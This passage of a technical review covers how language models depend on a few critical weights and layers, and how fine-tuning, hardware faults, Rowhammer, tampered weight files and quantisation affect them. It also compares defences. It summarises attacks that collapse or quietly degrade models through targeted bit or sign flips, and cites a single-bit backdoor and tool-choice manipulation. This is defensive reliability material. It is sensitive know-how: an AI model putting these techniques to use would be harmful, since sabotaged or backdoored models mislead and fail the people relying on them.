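Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, compared whole layers across more types of fine-tuning. They used four variants each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They zeroed all the weights in one layer at a time, which makes the software skip that layer, and tested each damaged model on two sets of mathematics problems.

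The same layers mattered most in nearly every variant: layer 23 in the Qwen models, and layers 15 and 18 in the Llama models. Removing these layers lowered mathematics scores by 60 to 80 percent, while removing any one layer lowered scores on the factual quiz TriviaQA by at most 10 to 30 percent. The pattern held at all five difficulty levels of one mathematics test.

A Qwen model without layer 23 still writes fluently, so the layers that matter for mathematics are not single points of failure. The models stopped producing coherent text only when they lost much earlier layers, which were layer 1 in the Qwen models and either of the first two layers in the Llama models. The mathematics results therefore show that particular layers stay important for one ability after fine-tuning. The loss of coherent text is more relevant to fatal components, but Nepal and colleagues describe it only briefly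 and do not compare its severity across variants.

Fine-tuning also seems to do most of its useful work elsewhere in the network. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned several chat models further and then put groups of neighbouring layers back to their earlier state. The more the loss rose, the more the fine-tuned model had needed the changes in those layers. The harm was greatest where the representation of the text changes most sharply from layer to layer, which in Llama-2-7B-Chat is between layers 8 and 14. The rank correlation was between −0.84 and −0.88 on five datasets. (It is negative because the calculation uses the similarity between layers, not the change.)

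The super weight of the Llama-2-7B family is in layer 1, well before that region. This fits the finding that its position stays the same after fine-tuning. However, a test that restores several layers at once could easily miss a small change to one weight.

### What the training loss rewards

Ordinary fine-tuning should leave the dependence in place because of the form of the training loss. The argument below is reasoning, not an experimental result.

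Let θ be all the model's weights, w a super weight, and θ₋w the same weights with w set to zero. Fine-tuning uses the gradient of L(θ), the intact model's log-loss on the fine-tuning data, and does not compute the damaged model's loss, L(θ₋w). If a change to the other weights would create a backup for w without affecting the intact model's predictions, it would not change L(θ), so the gradient does not move the weights towards it.

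Suppose instead that the software switches w off at random in a fraction q of the training steps. The average loss becomes

J(θ) = (1 − q) L(θ) + q L(θ₋w)

In Llama-7B, the log-loss on WikiText-2 is 1.74 with the super weight and 7.10 without it. If q is 0.1, J starts at about 2.28. If training then found a backup that raised the intact model's loss to 1.75 but lowered the damaged model's loss to 1.80, J would fall to about 1.76. The same change would increase the ordinary fine-tuning loss from 1.74 to 1.75.

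The second term does not depend on w, because w is zero there. That term therefore trains only the other weights to provide a backup, while w still receives its usual gradient from the first term.

This objective has a loophole. Another weight, v, could take over the job completely. The model would then survive the loss of w but collapse without v, and J would be just as low. To close the loophole, the training has to cover a set C of candidates and penalise the worst failure among them:

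J(θ) = L(θ) + λ max L(θ₋c), for c in C

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experimenter would also have to search periodically for new candidates and add them to C. Even then, the result might be a small critical set, where the model can survive the loss of any one weight but not two. Covering pairs as well would take many more test runs.

OLMo-1B would be an easy model to try this on, since removing one of its two listed super weights is enough to disrupt it. A control model would need the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, because extra training alone could change the dependence.

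### Training only the largest weights

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether super weights are good weights to fine-tune. If a model depends heavily on a few weights, adjusting only those might be an efficient way to teach it a task. They trained two OLMo models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing gets about 25 percent right.

They compared this with LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two much smaller matrices:

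W′ = W + (α/r) B A

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns and r is 8, then B and A have about 33,000 entries between them, but their product can change all 4.2 million entries of W. The constant α scales the update.

| Trained weights | Trainable parameters in OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B accuracy (%) | OLMo-7B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7 | 73.3 |
| Largest weights | 100 | 25.3 | 26.3 |
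| Largest weights | 4,096 | 26.3 | 26.1 |
| Largest weights | 8,192 | about 25 | about 25 |
| Largest weights and their neighbours | about 37,000 | 25.6 | 26.1 |
| Random down-projection weights | 4,096 | 64.2 | not tested |
| LoRA on down-projections | 1.3 million | 68.8 | not tested |
| LoRA on attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.9 | 77.3 |

Training only the largest weights caused both models' performance to collapse, while training the same number of random weights in the down-projections slightly improved OLMo-1B. The number of trainable weights therefore does not explain the collapse. The random control is a single run on one model, but a gap of 38 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

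Most of the trained positions can't be super weights in the usual sense. Yu and colleagues list two for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B, but the smallest experiment trained 100 positions. In their methods section, Subramanian and colleagues describe ranking weights by magnitude, but in their limitations they say they used the published coordinates. Either way, the experiments mainly show what happens when only very large weights are trained.

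They suggest that each trained weight changed independently while the weights around it stayed frozen, which broke the relations between them. The size of the training steps may be a simpler explanation. All the runs used the optimiser AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001, and AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. Three passes through 2,251 questions in batches of 16 take about 420 steps, so a weight could move by up to about 0.04. That would change the weight's contribution to the residual stream by 8 if its neuron's output is 200, but by only 0.004 if the output is 0.1. A learning rate harmless for random weights could therefore be destructive for weights attached to very active neurons. Repeating the runs at several lower rates would test this.

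Subramanian and colleagues also report that super weights are "stable" under LoRA, with an average change in size of 0.03 percent. Their standard LoRA runs updated only the attention matrices, not the down-projections that contain the super weights, so the super weights could not have changed. The result does not show how far super weights move when fine-tuning can update them.

The comparison between LoRA and random weights is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers repeated LoRA on the attention matrices with ten random seeds, OLMo-1B averaged 62.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.45, below the single run with random weights and far below the 66.9 percent in the table. OLMo-7B averaged 66.1 percent, worse than with no fine-tuning. The paper does not explain these differences.

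In another test, they found the 1,000 positions where LoRA had made its largest changes and trained again with those positions frozen. Accuracy in OLMo-1B was 62.8 percent, compared with 62.7 percent without freezing. They conclude that these positions are not individually critical. But the rest of the update could adapt during the second training run, so the result shows only that training can work without changing those positions. A finished model might still fail if it lost them.

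None of these experiments tested whether fine-tuning reduced the dependence on the original super weights. The researchers removed weights from the pre-trained OLMo models, but not from the fine-tuned ones.

### Repairing a model after the damage

The most direct evidence that training can replace a super weight is the informal repair of OLMo-1B in *Superweight surgery*. Training a correction to the damaged row removed about 93 percent of the added log-loss. This procedure is close to minimising L(θ₋w) with nearly everything else frozen.

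A model can therefore learn to work without a particular super weight, but it might still have another single point of failure. Yu and colleagues list a second super weight for OLMo-1B in the same row, and the repaired model may depend on it more than before.

The weight also has to stay at zero during the repair. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses how a simplified model recovers when a feature is removed once and training then continues freely. At first the model both rebuilds the old feature and relies more on a related one, but over a longer period it shifts back to the old feature.

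A small example shows the two phases. Suppose a model predicts a number from two inputs, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. It gives the first input a coefficient of 1. Someone sets this coefficient to zero, and gradient descent on the squared error then continues. At time t, the first coefficient has recovered to

1 − ½ (e^(−1.9t) + e^(−0.1t))

and the second coefficient has grown by

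½ (e^(−0.1t) − e^(−1.9t))

| Time | First coefficient | Growth of the second coefficient | Share of the added loss that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

By time 2, the model has recovered almost all of its performance but relies much less on the first input. By time 20, the old dependence has nearly returned. The paper therefore recommends such interventions more for fine-tuning, which can stop early, than for pre-training. The analysis may not carry over to super weights, which help produce a nearly constant value rather than a feature of the text. Still, it suggests that zeroing a weight once and then training freely for a long time would be a poor way to remove the dependence.

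Training sometimes fails to repair much larger damage. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, removed layers from three models one at a time, starting with the layers that changed the residual stream least. They applied the model's final step to the stream after each layer and calculated the average margin between the right option and the best wrong one:

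DM = average of (logit of the right option − highest logit of a wrong option)

They call the layers before this margin becomes positive the Silent Phase, and the layers after it the Decisive Phase. The change comes at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and at layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. The models tolerated losing layers from the Decisive Phase but collapsed once pruning reached the Silent Phase.

Boyu Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned pruned versions of Llama-3-8B for three passes through the data. Fine-tuning partly restored the positive margin in the model missing 12 of its 32 layers. The margin also improved in the models missing 13 or 14 layers, but it stayed below zero. Datta and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the collapse is "irreversible", a word the original paper also uses once. The results support the narrower claim that this amount of fine-tuning did not restore the margin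 after the loss of 13 layers.

A model can have a negative average margin and still answer most questions correctly. If it gets two questions right by a margin of 1 and one wrong by a margin of 3, its average margin is −0.33 and its accuracy is 67 percent. The study tested only multiple-choice questions, so it does not show whether the repaired models could write coherent text.

It is hard to attribute the collapse to the Silent Phase alone, because the pruning had already removed most of the later layers by the time it reached that phase. When the researchers removed only one layer at a time from Llama-3-8B, the model did not collapse. Its average score on seven tests was 68.7 percent without layer 17, in the Silent Phase, and 75.9 percent without layer 19, in the Decisive Phase.

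The failure to recover is also weak evidence about super weights, because removing 13 layers takes away about 40 percent of the model's layers and everything they could compute. When a model loses only one weight, nearly all of its parameters remain and can compensate for the loss, as the repair of OLMo-1B shows.

### Resetting attention heads in BLOOM

Another repair study, *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026), dealt with attention heads that were intact but that Schallon considered wasted. In four sizes of BLOOM, a family of open language models, 31 to 44 percent of the heads direct most of their attention to the first token.

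Schallon reset the query, key and value weights of these heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to random values. Schallon also set the matrix that writes each head's output into the residual stream to zero, so that the reset heads could not disturb the model at first. Schallon then trained only the reset heads, in two rounds.

| | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads classed as healthy, out of 384 | 242 | 341 | 379 |
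| Perplexity on the training text | 16.99 | 15.13 | 15.10 |
| Perplexity on 12 other prompts | 21.45 | 27.52 | 28.76 |

A head counts as "healthy" if it gives no more than half of its attention to the first token and still varies its attention enough, whether or not it does anything useful. On web text from C4, the model's perplexity rose from 32.4 originally to 74.1 after round 2. A version that Schallon trained on C4 text improved to 29.3, but ordinary fine-tuning on such text might have achieved the same.

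Many of these heads may not have needed repair, because a sink can switch off a head that has nothing useful to add. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that some such heads are expendable, even though the model as a whole may depend on the first token.

Schallon's explanation for the sinks also appears to be backwards. BLOOM lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens. In a model with H heads per layer, the slope for head h is

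m = 2^(−8(h+1)/H)

The affected heads have the gentlest slopes, although Schallon writes that they have the steepest. They have high numbers, and with 16 heads the slope falls from about 0.71 for head 0 to 0.004 for head 15. A gentle slope also makes sense because a head with a steep one could hardly attend to a first token hundreds of positions away.

Schallon reports that none of the collapsed heads recovered in 15 passes through the data when they were trained without being reset. Ordinary training can thus leave an established attention pattern in place even when a different pattern is possible. But these heads were attention sinks, not components whose loss breaks the model, and Schallon did not test whether resetting them changed how much the model depends on any one part.

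### Fine-tuning against spikes and sinks

No published study seems to fine-tune a model to withstand the loss of a critical weight, then remove the weight and measure the damage. The closest studies test ways to weaken massive activations or attention sinks, which are part of the mechanism behind the dependence.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) divides the methods against sinks into gated attention, modified softmax functions, learnable attention biases and changes to pre-training. Gates and biases give the model a deliberate replacement for the sink. A modified softmax removes the need for one. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* describes a version that Miller proposed in 2023, which adds a constant to the denominator:

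a_i = e^(s_i) / (1 + Σ_j e^(s_j))

Here s_i is the score of token i and a_i is its attention weight. If 100 tokens each score −8, ordinary softmax divides all the attention among them. With the added constant, they receive about 3 percent in total, so the head can output almost nothing without a sink.

Adding one of these mechanisms to a finished Llama model would not by itself remove the dependence on the super weight. The early block would still create the spike, and later blocks would still have weights adapted to it. Fine-tuning could train the heads to use the new mechanism, but the ordinary loss would not penalise the model for continuing to use the old one.

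A penalty on large activations would add some pressure. For every value h in the residual stream, the loss could include

μ max(0, |h| − c)²

where c is the largest value that goes unpunished and μ sets the strength of the penalty. This should shrink the spikes, but the dependence could move to another part. In models that Qiu and colleagues trained from scratch, a learned scaling weight took over part of the job when activations became smaller. Penalising attention to the first token could likewise lead the model to form a sink on another token.

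Zeru Shi and colleagues tried a milder intervention during fine-tuning, hiding some of the first token's coordinates from the attention blocks. They also tried adding gated attention to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B at this stage, but it scored worse than their own method. Gated attention worked well in models that had it throughout pre-training, so a short period of fine-tuning may not be enough for a model to adapt to it.

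The method changes only the input to the attention blocks. The spike remains in the residual stream, and the feed-forward blocks still receive it in full. So the model could still collapse when it loses the weight that creates the spike, even if the method weakens the sinks as intended.

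## What the findings mean for models in use

Someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot zero one of its weights, because running a model doesn't change its weights. A prompt changes the activations, but it can rarely stop a massive activation from forming. Almost any first token develops one in the Llama and Qwen models that researchers tested, and chat software usually puts its own fixed text before the user's. In every removal experiment, the researchers could edit the weights or the program that runs the model.

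In a deployed model, a stored weight can change because of a hardware fault, deliberate memory corruption, an altered weight file or compression. Compression is routine and changes nearly every weight.

### Hardware faults

Radiation, unstable voltage, and ageing or badly made parts can flip bits in memory or make a chip miscalculate. Engineers call such a fault silent data corruption if it raises no error signal (*TrainSDC*, 2026). *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) adds that this corruption can get past error-correcting memory.

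These faults can occur without an attacker, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites reports of them from two companies. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of pre-training on a cluster of 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

Meta's figure works out to one interruption per 144,000 GPU-days, or about one every 400 years for a single GPU. The true fault rate is probably higher, because Meta could count only corruption that stopped a job and that engineers traced to its cause. Both figures come from training, so they do not show how often a model in use ends up with a wrong weight.

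### What one flipped bit does to a number

The damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on which bit it is. A common 16-bit format, FP16, stores a number as one sign bit s, five exponent bits e and ten mantissa bits m:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e−15) × (1 + m/1024)

The exponent sets the scale of a floating-point number, and the mantissa gives its significant digits. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses the number 0.5 as an example.

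| Bit flipped | Stored bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | 0.5005 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0 01110 1000000000 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

If this weight is in a down-projection and its neuron has an output of only 0.1, the exponent flip makes the neuron add about 3,300 to one coordinate of the residual stream. This false spike is larger than the largest massive activation listed for Llama 2 7B. The same flip would change a weight of exactly 2 to 0, as in the removal experiments.

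BF16, another 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, and flipping the highest one multiplies a small weight by about 3 × 10³⁸. Eight-bit integers are much safer in this respect because they have no exponent. The software multiplies each integer by a fixed scale, so a flip can make a weight at most slightly larger than the largest one that shares its scale.

Tests on running models agree with this arithmetic. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports that flips in low-order bits barely affect a language model's accuracy. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv flipped the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model's accuracy on 50 mathematics problems fell from 78 percent to 6 percent.

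Flipping a bit in the exponent of almost any weight, even an unimportant one, can ruin a model, whereas very few weights ruin a model when removed. The lists of super weights therefore cover only a small part of the risk from hardware faults.

### Random faults in language models

Most random bit flips do much less harm. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit at a time in three models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on 13 tasks. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 5 points on tests that require written answers.

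The largest drop was on the programming test HumanEval, where flipping a single bit in the stored weights lowered the average score from 42.4 to 37.4 percent, a loss of about 12 percent of the programs that the models would otherwise have got right. The average does not show whether many flips did slight damage or a few did severe damage. Flips in the exponent could account for much of the drop, since one random flip in 16 hits the highest exponent bit.

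Huang and colleagues also found that faults in the last three or four blocks did the most harm. This seems to conflict with the evidence that critical components are early, but their test could not have disturbed the massive activation, which the first token normally carries. They introduced the faults only while the model was processing the last token of the prompt, after it had processed the first token and stored the result. The test does show that later blocks can correct an ordinary error from an early block, and that few blocks remain to correct an error near the end.

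The down-projection was the most sensitive part of the last block. Faults there lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no test BoolQ from 85.0 to 74.6 percent in Gemma-7B and from 82.1 to 72.1 percent in a DeepSeek model.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, looked for rare collapses instead of average losses. They stored the weights as 8-bit integers and flipped each bit with a probability of 3 in 10,000, far above any normal fault rate. In the small model OPT-125M, perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials. They then examined some of these trials and found individual bits that could cause a collapse alone. The bits belonged to weights that multiply the same input coordinate, where activations reach about 6 while neighbouring ones stay below about 0.2. The change in a layer's output is the change in the weight times its input:

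Δy = x ΔW

The same error in a weight therefore does about 30 times as much damage at that coordinate. Losing super weights is dangerous for a similar reason.

Llama-2-7B received about 15.5 million flips per trial and failed in 1 of 1,000 trials, while Qwen2.5-7B failed in 34. If single bits caused these failures too, dividing the failure rate by the flip probability gives a rough count of fatal bits, about 3 for Llama and 113 for Qwen. The Llama estimate is much less certain because it rests on a single failure. Each model has about 52 billion bits in the tested weights, so a random flip in Qwen would have about a 1 in 460 million chance of hitting a fatal bit. An accidental flip in 8-bit weights is therefore very unlikely to hit one of a model's weakest points.

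### Deliberate corruption of memory

Rare weak points matter more when an attacker can target them. Rowhammer is a hardware weakness in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells flips bits in nearby rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card that cloud companies also offer.

Their threat model assumes that the attacker can run programs on the same card as the victim, that both have data in the same memory bank and that error correction is off. A user who only sends prompts to a model has no such access.

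Lin and colleagues produced eight bit flips and tested four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. For each flip and model, they made 50 attempts on different weights and reported the worst result. Two of the flips changed the highest exponent bit, and each cut average accuracy from 71.3 percent to less than 0.1 percent. The other two changed bits in the mantissa and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points in every model.

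The researchers did not test any language models and found no bit flips on the other two cards they tried, an A100 and an RTX 3080. They reported the weakness to NVIDIA in January 2025, and NVIDIA confirmed it.

Studies of language models have so far simulated bit flips in software, which shows what a flip would do but not whether an attacker could cause one. Guo and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows all the weights and can change one bit. They allowed only flips that kept a weight within the normal range for its layer, so a check for oversized weights would not detect them.

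Flipping one bit reduced accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU to zero in all seven models tested in BF16, which had scored between 53 and 77 percent before the flip. Since guessing would score about 25 percent, the damaged models must have stopped giving valid answers. Each result is the best of three searches on only 100 questions, but a drop to zero is too large to be due to chance.

These weights are not necessarily single points of failure in the strict sense, because changing a weight can break the model even if removing it does not. But their locations partly match the earlier evidence. Many of the critical bits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are in the down-projection of layer 1. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix, they still found 18 critical bits, mostly in the down-projection of layer 0. In Gemma3-12B, by contrast, the critical bits cluster in layers 11 to 17.

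Galil and colleagues flipped only the signs of weights, which they chose mainly by size and without using any data. Flipping two signs in Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced its accuracy on the 50 mathematics problems from 78 percent to zero and made it repeat the same sentence endlessly. The two weights are in expert 68 of layer 1 and expert 82 of layer 3, two of the three super experts that Su's group had identified. The model still scored 70 percent after 27 random sign flips.

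Reversing the signs of critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct raised its perplexity fairly little, but perplexity can understate the damage to long chains of reasoning.

All of these are laboratory results, and none of the papers describes such an attack on a model in service.

### Altered weight files

An attacker who can write to a model's weight file needs much less technical skill to change it than to flip a bit in memory. The attacker could be someone with access to a company's storage or a distributor of a modified copy of an open model. Galil and colleagues also list compromised firmware (the software built into hardware components) and malicious software with full control of the system as routes of attack.

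In the removal experiments, zeroing the super weight of Llama-7B made the model produce gibberish. This edit changes two bytes in a file of more than 13 gigabytes and leaves the file size the same. But a saboteur would gain little from it, because users would notice the gibberish immediately and the operator could reload a clean copy.

Subtler changes are a greater concern. Liu and Chen cite one study in which flipping a single bit planted a backdoor, and another in which bit flips changed which tools a language-model agent used. These attacks do not depend on super weights, the weights whose loss destroys coherent text, so protecting super weights alone would not stop them. Neither Liu and Chen nor Galil and colleagues report a real case of someone sabotaging a deployed model by editing its critical weights.

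### Compression

Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Round-to-nearest quantisation, the simplest method, divides the range of a block of numbers into equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest level. With N bits, the step is

Δ = (max − min) / (2^N − 1)

Suppose a block contains weights between −0.1 and 0.1, plus one weight of 2. With 4 bits, the step between values is 2.1/15, or 0.14, so all the ordinary weights round to one of only two values. Without the outlier, the step would be about 0.013, and they could take 16 different values. Clipping the outlier to 0.1 would allow this finer step, but if the outlier is a super weight, clipping would remove 95 percent of its value.

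Yu and colleagues avoid both problems by handling the critical value separately. For weights, they clip the outliers, quantise the block and restore the super weight at 16 bits. For activations, they replace the massive activation with the median before quantising and restore it afterwards. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2 with weights and activations at 8 bits. SmoothQuant, an established method, rescales every activation coordinate and needs sample data to choose the scales.

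| Model | 16 bits | Plain 8 bits | 8 bits, massive activation restored | SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 5.71 |
| Llama-13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 5.13 |
| Llama-30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 | 4.20 |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 | not applicable |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | not applicable |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | not reported |

In the Llama models, restoring one value gives 71 to 83 percent of SmoothQuant's improvement. It recovers 60 percent of the performance lost relative to the 16-bit model in Llama-7B, and about 45 percent in the two larger Llama models. The benefit is large in the OLMo models and negligible in Mistral-7B.

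None of these models collapses under plain 8-bit quantisation. The largest value in a block sets the range, so rounding preserves it almost exactly, while the smaller values lose precision. Models based on Llama 70B also tolerated a halving of their critical neurons, so a small rounding error in a spike should hardly matter. Quantisation becomes dangerous when it clips a critical value and does not restore it.

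Yu and colleagues also report that restoring the super weight limits the loss of quality when 4-bit quantisation uses larger blocks. Larger blocks save space because the software stores fewer scales.

Other methods already protected super weights without singling them out. AWQ scales up important weights before rounding and enlarges the super weight of Llama-7B by a factor of 12. SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05 percent of weights at 16 bits, which is over three million weights in Llama-7B and always includes the super weight.

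Rotation methods such as QuaRot spread the outliers out. If X holds a layer's inputs, W its weights and Q a rotation, then QQᵀ leaves everything unchanged, and

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The software stores QᵀW in place of W and rotates the inputs by Q as the model runs, so the layer's result is the same apart from rounding. A rotation can spread a single spike of 1,000 evenly over 4,096 coordinates, leaving about 16 in each.

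Rotation also spreads each original weight's contribution over many stored weights. The network still needs that contribution but no longer depends on one stored number for it. Liu and Chen developed a version of rotation to protect models against bit flips. They had to change thousands of stored bits in the rotated model to reproduce the effect of a fatal one-bit fault.

Four rotated models each went through 1,000 random-fault trials without a failure. The highest perplexity for Qwen2.5-7B was 8.4, compared with 32,500 without protection. QuaRot, which was designed for compression, did equally well in this test.

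### One list for many products

Companies build many products on a few open base models. Fine-tuning tends to leave a model's critical coordinates unchanged, so the directory that Apple published for nine models could also apply to many models fine-tuned from them.

In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested a similar risk with simulated bit flips. They searched three base models for bits that do damage when flipped, then flipped the same bits, one at a time, in nine models that had been trained further to accept images. They assumed an attacker who knows which base model a product uses but cannot see the product's own weights.

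The most damaging search method for Llama-2-7B selected 64 bits, each of which cut accuracy by at least half in all three derived models. With the same method, 62 or 63 of the 64 bits had this effect in the models based on Mistral-7B. Models based on Gemma-2-2B were much more resistant, with at most six such bits from any search method.

Perplexity shows the damage to Llama-2-7B itself more clearly than accuracy on MMLU does. Of the 64 bit flips, 61 raised its perplexity to at least 1,000, but only one halved its MMLU accuracy, which makes the model seem less damaged than the models derived from it. The intact model scores 47.1 percent on MMLU, so a drop to the 25 percent expected from guessing is a loss of 47 percent, just short of half.

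Keeping such lists secret would offer little protection. Anyone with a copy of an open model can look for super weights with a single prompt, and the search by Guo and colleagues took 12 to 18 minutes on one GPU. An attacker's main obstacle is getting write access to the deployed model.

A short list also makes the values easy to protect with a backup copy. Apple's directory has at most six entries per model, so the values take up at most 12 bytes at 16 bits each. Fine-tuning can slightly change the values even if their positions stay the same, so the copy should come from the fine-tuned model.

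This would protect a model against losing its known super weights but not against harmful changes elsewhere. Galil and colleagues tested wider protection on image classifiers, using an attack that searches for vulnerable bits. Protecting 0.001 percent of the parameters in ResNet-50 cut its average accuracy loss from 94 to 39 percent, and protecting 1 percent cut it to about 1 percent. MobileNet-V2 still lost 44 percent with 1 percent of its parameters protected. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a backup of 1 percent would take about 140 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

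### Obvious collapse and unnoticed damage

A model that writes gibberish is useless but easy to detect. Many of the flips that Xiaomeng Wang and colleagues tested made a model produce the same output, such as a blank line, for more than half of its inputs. Operators could detect such failures by counting repeated outputs.

Slight damage can go unnoticed for much longer. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that flips about 50 bits and makes a model much less capable while its text stays fluent. Accidental faults can also be subtle. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists drifting meaning among their possible effects, and Huang and colleagues saw a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese.

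The size of a fault's first visible effect does not reliably predict lasting harm. In *TrainSDC*'s training experiments, faults in feed-forward blocks caused larger but briefer jumps in the loss, while faults in attention queries and keys did more persistent damage.

A small loss in performance may not show up in a benchmark score. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score near 42 percent has a standard error of almost 4 points. A 5-point drop between scores on different sets of problems could therefore be chance. Comparing the model's exact outputs on the same problems before and after the suspected loss is much more sensitive, although a change in software or hardware can also alter outputs slightly.

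A model can also lose its backups without any obvious change. When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, it would still have passed a right-or-wrong test with two of its three critical neurons masked, but masking the third made it collapse. A test that also records the probability of the right answer could give a warning, because that probability had already dropped with two neurons masked.

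### Protections compared

The costs of error-correcting memory and rotation in this table are measurements. The other rows follow from how each protection works.

| Protection | Cost | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | On an A6000, 6.5% of memory and a 3–10% slowdown | Single bit flips in memory | Wrong calculations, some multiple flips, files altered before loading |
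| Checksum when loading weights | One pass through the file | Changes to the file | Changes after loading |
| Copies of critical values | A few bytes for known super weights | Changes to those values | Changes to other weights |
| Range check on massive activations | A few comparisons per prompt | Loss of the spike | Damage that leaves the spike intact |
| Test prompts at start-up | A few seconds of computing | Total collapse | Most slight damage, later faults |
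| Rotation | Up to 0.6% more storage, 5–14% slower reading of prompts | Flips in the main weight matrices | Flips in normalisation weights, embeddings and quantisation scales |

Error-correcting memory is the most useful first step against bit flips. Lin and colleagues expect it to stop their attack on the A6000, where it is optional and normally off. Newer cards such as the H100 have error correction built into the memory chips. It can correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two, but more can defeat it.

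*ReaLM* (2025) points out that memory protection does not help if the processor calculates a wrong result from correct data. Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token of an answer twice and comparing the results. This can catch a temporary error, but a damaged weight would give the same wrong token both times.

An operator can also use a checksum to check the calculation itself. If a layer computes y = xW, the sum of its outputs should equal the dot product of x and the row sums of W. The operator can store these row sums while the weights are known to be correct. A later mismatch larger than rounding error means that either a weight has changed or the calculation went wrong.

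A checksum on the weight file works only if the reference value comes from a trusted source, because someone who can replace the file may also be able to replace a checksum stored beside it. Repeating the check on the weights in memory would also catch changes after loading, but it would require reading all the weights again.

How a defence responds to a fault matters as much as whether it detects it. RADAR, an older defence that Liu and Chen tested, checks weights in groups and zeroes any group that looks corrupted. It failed in all 1,000 trials on each of four models. The test was unusually harsh, since about 70 percent of the groups of 512 weights would have contained at least one flip. But even a single fault could break the model if it fell in a group containing a super weight, because RADAR would zero the super weight too. Reloading the original values instead of zeroing the group avoids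 this risk.

Range checks can backfire in a similar way. A rule that treats every very large activation as an error and resets it to zero would delete the massive activations that Llama models need. The check has to be based on the usual coordinate and size of these activations, and raise an alarm if a value is missing or far from normal. In Llama 2 13B, the largest one normally varies so little that even a modest change would stand out.

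Some newer defences store repair information inside the weights. *SANAI* (2026) reports that this approach needs no extra memory and kept perplexity close to normal with random errors in up to 6 percent of bits. Accuracy in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models worsened sooner than perplexity did, so an operator who monitored only perplexity would miss part of the damage.
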